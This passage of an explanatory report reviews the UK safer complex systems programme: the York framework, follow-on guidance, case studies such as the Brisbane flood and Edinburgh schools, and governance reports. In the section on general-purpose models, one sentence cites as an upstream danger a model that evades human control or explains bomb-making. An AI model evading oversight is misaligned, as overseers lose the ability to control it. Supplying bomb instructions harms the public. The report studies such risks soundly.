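The three layers have spread further than the rest of the framework. Engineering X uses them in *Governance mechanisms and approaches for complex systems definitions*, but describes the task and technical layer as "informal governance". This is quite different from the York team's meaning, which included the equipment itself.

The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body, published *Safely managing the emergent properties of complex systems*, probably in January 2022. This short guide for engineers and their managers cites the York report for the three layers and for the point that complexity does not depend on size. Most of its advice is about how people should behave. Managers should prepare for unlikely catastrophes and let their teams report bad news, and engineers should judge when they understand a system well enough to act.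 The guide does not discuss AI, although it encourages managers to use new technology as long as humans remain accountable for decisions.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association of safety specialists, has done more with the subject. Its working group on safer complex systems aims to produce practical guidance for the whole life of a system. The group builds on the work of the Academy and the IET, according to its page, *Safer Complex Systems Working Group (SCSWG)*, which lists the York report among its background materials.

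The first version, *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Complex Systems v1*, came out in January 2025 with an appendix on the inadequacies of traditional techniques. The group then tried it on possible projects, and Hobbs and Parsons report in *Complex Systems Guidance* (2025) that this produced surprises, which led to changes. Version 2.0 followed on 4 February 2026 as *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Engineered Complex Systems (v2.0)*.

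The guidance from the Club's group describes tools that can replace or supplement the traditional ones at each stage of a system's life, whereas McDermid and colleagues declined to list suitable techniques. It is meant to help people justify operating a complex system when the traditional assumptions no longer hold. Its scope is narrower than that of the York framework because it covers only engineered systems. These include new combinations of existing systems and services that people use for safety purposes, but probably not something like the worldwide supply of masks.

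AI does not seem to be central to the guidance. The group's summary of version 2.0 does not mention it, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2026) lists a separate Safe AI Working Group in its symposium programme. The complex systems group turned to AI in May 2026, after version 2.0 was out. The meeting materials include an example of an AI accident report and a talk on ISO/IEC TS 22440, an international specification on functional safety and AI. The group had a draft of version 2.3 by the end of June, so later editions may cover AI in more detail.

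### General-purpose models and agents

The York report's AI examples are narrow models that recognise objects or advise on one disease. General-purpose models can answer questions and write software in almost any field, and AI agents use them to carry out whole tasks. No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply the York framework to these models or agents.

The closest work, also from York, is *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), which distinguishes two approaches. Traditional safety engineers work "downstream", assessing a system where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather. Researchers on the most advanced AI models mostly work "upstream", on dangers that do not depend on one application, such as a model that evades human control or explains how to make a bomb.

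Other York researchers are adapting the safety case for AI. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes an argument that covers the whole system around an AI model. In *What's Your Context* (2025), Feakins, Habli and Morgan examine general-purpose AI in safety-critical settings, including conversational assistants for clinical use. They warn that the way developers build such models can be too complex for assurance methods tied to one context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by the same three researchers, reconsiders the foundations of safety cases for the most advanced models.

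Context would also be the main difficulty in applying the York framework to these models. McDermid and colleagues want manufacturers to state the limits within which a system is safe, which is hard for a product that people can use for almost anything. The semantic gap is wider too, because there is a right answer for every frame a pedestrian detector processes, but not for every decision an agent makes when told to sort out a hospital's appointments.

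## What did the case studies and governance projects find?

Engineering X called for case study proposals in 2020 and, in May 2022, published all but one of the 19 studies it had announced. The missing study, by the research organisation TWI, is on energy infrastructure. When the Royal Academy of Engineering announced the finished set, it still mentioned offshore wind turbines, presumably TWI's subject, but did not list the study or say why it was missing.

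Six of the 18 studies cover only Britain and three cover only Australia. Others look at Chile, Colombia, the Netherlands, Bangladesh and South Africa, though people based in Britain led twelve of the projects. Seven studies are about transport, and the rest cover subjects from wildfires to nursing homes. Ten deal with events already well documented, and eight needed substantial new research, according to Engineering X's *Safer Complex Systems Case Studies* (2022).

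### A dam with two purposes

The Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane in Australia, stores water for droughts and holds back floods. A full reservoir is best for droughts and an empty one for floods, so the dam's operators keep some space above the normal full level for floodwater. In January 2011 that space was not enough, and the flood affected more than 14,000 properties in the city and killed 24 or 25 people in the region (the case study gives both figures).

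Punzo explains in *Cyber-physical system shortfalls in the 2011 Brisbane flood* that the dam's operators had few choices by then. In October 2010, forecasters had told the state government there was a 75% chance of above-median rainfall. The responsible minister asked for urgent advice on lowering the reservoirs, and the formal reply came on 24 December, after local floods had begun. The advisers thought that lowering the two main reservoirs to 95% would make almost no difference, and that a useful release would have to be at least 16%. The minister decided to do nothing. The region had just come out of a ten-year drought, which may have made it hard to throw water away.

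When the lake neared the level at which emergency plugs would have released the water anyway, the operators opened the gates fully. An official inquiry found that they had acted reasonably.

The city council had also allowed more building on the flood plain than the science supported. It based its planning limits on the height of a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year, which it put at 3.7 metres. A 1998 study gave a best estimate of 5.34 metres, and two further analyses gave figures close to 5 metres, but the council kept its figure. In 2003 a special commission had five weeks to produce another estimate, without new modelling, and eventually arrived at 3.16 metres. The 2011 flood reached 4.45 metres.

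Punzo fits these events into the York framework but finds that its separate layers leave out the important factor of speed. The operators could respond within hours, while the decisions that would have given them more room took months or years.

Punzo also writes that the dam's operation aggravated the flood. This seems too strong, because the same study reports that the dams never released water as fast as it came in, so they reduced the flood, though by less than they might have. There is no estimate of how much lower the water would have been if the minister had acted in October.

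Punzo uses "cyber-physical" for any physical equipment under close human control, so the study is less about software than the term suggests. Its main software proposal is a tool that would forecast each day how full the reservoir should be, to give officials a recommendation free of human bias.

### Rules designed to change

The Dutch Delta Programme, which protects the Netherlands from floods and freshwater shortages, is one of the success stories among the case studies. After a flood in 1953 killed 1,836 people, the Dutch spent about €5 billion on barriers and dykes over several decades. Climate change then threatened to make the calculations behind them out of date.

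In 2012 the Dutch parliament passed a Delta Act that set out how the plan would be revised. Judge and Petersen's *Planned Adaptive Regulation* describes the main parts. An independent Delta Commissioner drafts the yearly investment programme and reports directly to parliament, but cannot make the final decisions. A dedicated fund provides an average of €1.25 billion a year until 2032. Officials review the main strategic decisions every six years.

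Planners also draw "adaptation pathways", which map the options and mark the point at which each would no longer be enough. For example, raising a dyke might be enough until the sea has risen by a certain amount. Planners work out in advance what they would do next and how early they would have to start. The programme has 14 such pathways, extending to 2100, and a group of research institutes watches for signs that a switch is needed.

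The safety standard also changed in 2017. It had been based on the chance that water would rise above a dyke, but it now limits an individual's chance of dying in a flood to 1 in 100,000 a year. Local authorities can therefore meet it by strengthening dykes, building on higher ground or preparing a reliable evacuation plan.

Judge and Petersen call the general method planned adaptive regulation, in which rules come with a set procedure for revising them as evidence arrives. They recommend it for fast-moving technologies, but the Dutch had unusual advantages: they agreed on the goal, had secure funding and had run local water boards since the 13th century. A regulator facing a new industry is unlikely to have any of these, and Judge and Petersen accept that the costs could be prohibitive elsewhere.

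The programme's success is also hard to assess. The new infrastructure is easy to see, but Judge and Petersen report that nobody has a good way to measure whether the whole system is adapting fast enough. In addition, people who trust the dykes completely may not prepare for an emergency.

### Walls that nobody checked

In January 2016 about nine tonnes of masonry fell from Oxgangs Primary School in Edinburgh during a storm. It happened outside school hours, so nobody was hurt. The city then fully or partly closed 16 other schools built under the same contract while engineers inspected and repaired them.

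The wall had two layers with a gap between them, and metal ties were supposed to hold the layers together. The gap was too wide, so many of the ties did not reach far enough into the outer layer. The wind was strong but within what the design allowed for.

Gosling, Naim and colleagues trace the fault back through the project in *Complex systemic failures in the Edinburgh Schools case*. The council used a public-private partnership, and its private partner passed the work to a joint venture, which hired other contractors. The architects and engineers had no contract with the firms doing the building. The bricklayers did not have the drawings showing how deep to set the ties, and they were paid by the number of bricks they laid. The council appointed no clerk of works, an inspector who checks the building work for the client, and the building officers who visited mostly looked at the drains.

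Gosling and colleagues accept that building a cavity wall is simple. They argue that the mistake was to treat the contracts around it as simple too, and to assume that responsibility could pass down several layers without anybody checking the result. Their account is fair, but it also describes an ordinary inspection failure with a well-known remedy. The case fits Cooper's view that many such systems are only complicated. But the problem went beyond one careless builder, since the BBC later reported similar defects at 72 more Scottish schools.

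### What the cases had in common

Engineering X drew nine themes from the set. People treated safety as an engineering matter when it was a cultural or social one, and used tools made for complicated systems on complex ones. They did not think about the whole system over its lifetime, left their assumptions unchecked and kept poor data. They paid little attention to governance early on and did not make clear who was responsible for what. The organisations wanted different things, and a culture focused on blame or on finishing the project stopped them from sharing information.

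The Edinburgh case fits most of these themes, but they are so general that they would fit most accident inquiries. Engineering X does not say how many of the studies support each theme. It notes that the themes resemble the conclusions of one of the studies, by Judge and Elahi.

*Beyond the limits of knowledge*, the long version of that study by Judge, Elahi and colleagues, examines failures that occur at the boundaries people draw around a system. Some decision-makers ignore the system's surroundings, as when a Japanese company ran the Fukushima nuclear plant on a coast exposed to tsunamis. Others miss connections that have built up over the years, or do not receive information from another department. In many of the cases, somebody already had the missing knowledge, as with the rejected flood estimates in Brisbane.

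*Improving resilience to major safety events by analysing case studies*, Engineering X's comparison of twelve major accidents, found that companies and regulators often worked hard to apply the lessons of an accident, but typically only in the sector where it happened.

The programme asked the authors whether the York framework suited their cases. The framework was often adequate for engineered systems, but the study of volunteer networks in Chile found issues that did not fit it and added a second framework designed for social systems.

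### Governing where officials cannot reach

The case studies pointed to governance as a common weakness, so in 2022 the programme commissioned four reports on it, known as the Govern reports. Elliott, a systems engineer and barrister who chaired this work, wrote in a personal retrospective (2024) that all four were to use workshops with people from different backgrounds.

One report covered the informal settlements of Dhaka and Cape Town, which a case study on fire had also examined. According to Elliott's summary, the people who live with the risk and the organisations trying to reduce it do not coordinate. Residents can receive technical advice or firefighting equipment that does not suit where they live, which may increase the danger. The report treats fire as a matter of injustice because the people most at risk are the least likely to be heard, and it recommends developing safety measures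 with them.

In Kenya, a rural electrification programme brought power lines to villages but did not allow for the shortage of qualified, affordable electricians to connect homes over the last hundred metres. Households hired unapproved fitters, who installed unsafe wiring, and the regulator had far too few staff to inspect all the connections. Engineering X's *Governance of safer electricity systems in Kenya* therefore recommends improving the skills of the informal technicians, on whom electrification already depends. This is more practical than tightening rules that nobody can enforce, although it does not settle who would pay for the training.

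### Influence, rules and judgement

The other two reports are about regulation and learning in general. Judge and Elahi based *Regulation fit-for-complexity* on their earlier research, further reading, conversations with experts and two workshops. They argue that laws depend on predictable causes and on a "dutyholder" (a person or company accountable for safety), but that complex systems may have neither.

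One example is a lightning strike in August 2019 that led to a power cut for more than a million British customers. The transmission network responded as intended, and power was back in about 45 minutes. But the disturbance tripped the control systems on 60 commuter trains, half of which needed a technician to restart them in person. The operators cancelled 371 trains, and most of the public anger was about the railways.

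Judge and Elahi expect regulators to use "hard powers", such as formal rules and enforcement, in more targeted ways, and to rely more on "soft powers", such as influence, coalitions and shared data. They also want regulators to accept that they can steer a complex system but not control it. The argument is strongest where no single organisation is in charge. It is less clear what a regulator should do when a company ignores its influence. More data about the Edinburgh schools, for example, would have helped only if someone had been obliged to act on it.

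In *Learning from failures in complex systems*, Denyer and Pilbeam asked why organisations so often fail to apply the lessons of accidents. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds. Thirty British safety experts, recruited through social networks, formed two panels of 15, and each panel held three online workshops. The experts described 77 failures and gave 539 reasons for them. They then proposed 671 practices that might prevent such failures. Denyer and Pilbeam sorted these practices into 18 categories, including maintenance, leadership and training.

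Denyer and Pilbeam also distinguish rules, which tell people exactly what to do, from principles, which leave room for judgement. The experts found rules easier to put into practice, but Denyer and Pilbeam warn that relying too much on rules can encourage box-ticking. They recommend a mixture that depends on the situation.

The study is good evidence of what experienced British safety professionals recommend, but it did not test whether any of the practices work. Some of the categories also overlap, such as "incident response and learning" and "learning from incidents and accidents".

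### The alarm button

Elliott uses an example to explain what governance adds to management. Many frail people wear a button that calls for help. Help arrives only if the button has a working battery, the home has electricity and a telephone connection, and the care organisation's office has power. The carer also needs a working mobile phone, fuel and a passable road.

Elliott distinguishes management, which is about how to do something and delivers an output, from governance, which is about what to do and delivers an outcome. Here the output is a good alarm button, for which the manufacturer is responsible, and the outcome is that somebody comes in time. Every company in the chain could manage its own part well and the user could still be left on the floor, because nobody is accountable for the whole. A storm like Desmond could break several links at once.

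Elliott wants a governance body for such systems that would bring the organisations together and answer for the result without managing those organisations. It could be a formal commissioner or an informal group. Elliott says the body must have the power to deliver the outcome, but concedes that an informal one would be hard to hold to account. Elliott also suggests that the British Treasury's guidance on spending and risk could require officials to analyse the wider system before starting a new project.

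### Six draft principles

The programme combined the four reports and the case studies into six "emerging principles", set out in Engineering X's *Safer Governance of Complex systems*:

- Teach systems thinking, the habit of looking at how parts affect each other, as a core skill.
- Build the ability to use systems methods inside organisations.
- Strengthen enforcement and accountability, and recognise informal governance.
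- Monitor systems better and adapt when new problems emerge.
- Include people in a way that gives them real influence.
- Treat failure as a chance to learn, and share responsibility for safety.

On 3 December 2024 the programme discussed the principles online with 27 researchers and practitioners from nine countries. Those on inclusion and systems thinking received the most support, according to Engineering X's *Governance of Complex Systems* (2024).

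One group had a heated discussion about regulation. Some participants thought it could adapt to complex systems, and others thought it was too blunt a tool. People in other groups called the third principle "more a challenge than a principle", because they still could not see how to achieve accountability when many organisations are involved.

Monitoring also divided the participants. Some worried about expensive tools that nobody has a reason to use, about privacy, and about being "buried in data". One warned against measuring proxies and forgetting the real outcomes. The Brisbane case partly supports the sceptics, since the government there had a good forecast and did not act on it.

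Another participant agreed with building skills inside organisations but did not believe there was a toolkit that people without a background in systems thinking could use. This complaint is awkward for a programme that had been running for five years. The Engineering Professors' Council's *Spotlight on complex systems* describes a Complex Systems Toolkit with an exercise on investigating a rail failure, but that is teaching material for engineers, and a manager or local official would need something different.

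Participants also asked who decides what counts as a failure. A fire that destroys 50 homes but kills nobody could be a success or a disaster, depending on who judges it. One participant was surprised that the principles left out incentives, a reasonable objection given how Edinburgh's bricklayers were paid.

### How strong is the evidence?

Most of the case studies examine events whose outcome the authors already knew, which makes warnings look clearer than they were at the time. Judge and colleagues acknowledge this problem and argue that looking for patterns across many cases reduces it. Comparing cases helps offset the quirks of a single investigation, but it does less to correct for hindsight if most of the cases are known failures.

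The studies also have no comparison group, so it is hard to tell which of the many factors in each case mattered most. Gosling and colleagues blame layers of subcontracting and the lack of a clerk of works, but do not compare the Edinburgh schools with similar ones whose walls were sound. Punzo does not compare Brisbane with a city whose officials lowered their reservoirs in time.

Some of the programme's advisers received grants and also had other roles in producing the evidence. Two experts and the steering committee reviewed each proposal. Engineering X lists Roger Kemp and John Beckford, who both wrote case studies, among the committee's members and mentors, but does not say whether they stood aside when the committee considered their own proposals. Elliott chaired the governance work and then summarised its findings, and Judge co-wrote one of the Govern reports.

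The overlap may have affected the conclusions. Engineering X's closing chapter compares a conventional method of assessing railway risk with a newer model by Brian Haddock and Beckford, and clearly favours the newer one. At one point the chapter calls the model's premise "our assumption", which suggests that one of the model's creators wrote the passage.

Case studies can still be useful where statistics are not. In 1998 a single wheel failure at Eschede in Germany killed more than 100 people, a risk that someone relying on British figures might overlook. Britain's main-line railways have averaged 1.3 deaths a year since 2003, excluding suicides, trespassers and people at level crossings, and none was caused by a broken wheel. One well-described case is enough to show that something can happen. Brisbane shows that operators can follow their manual and still face a disaster, and the Delta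 Act shows that a parliament can commit money to a problem decades away. Neither case shows how often this happens, or whether the same solution would work elsewhere.

None of the case studies or the four Govern reports has AI in its title. Judge and Elahi mention AI as an example of a technology that regulators struggle with, and the programme suggests, on its page about the six principles, using AI to help monitor complex systems, with human oversight.

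Engineering X's case study collection and governance material report no evaluation of whether the programme has made anyone safer. Engineering X describes the six principles as "not conclusive" and leaves open how well they would work in practice.
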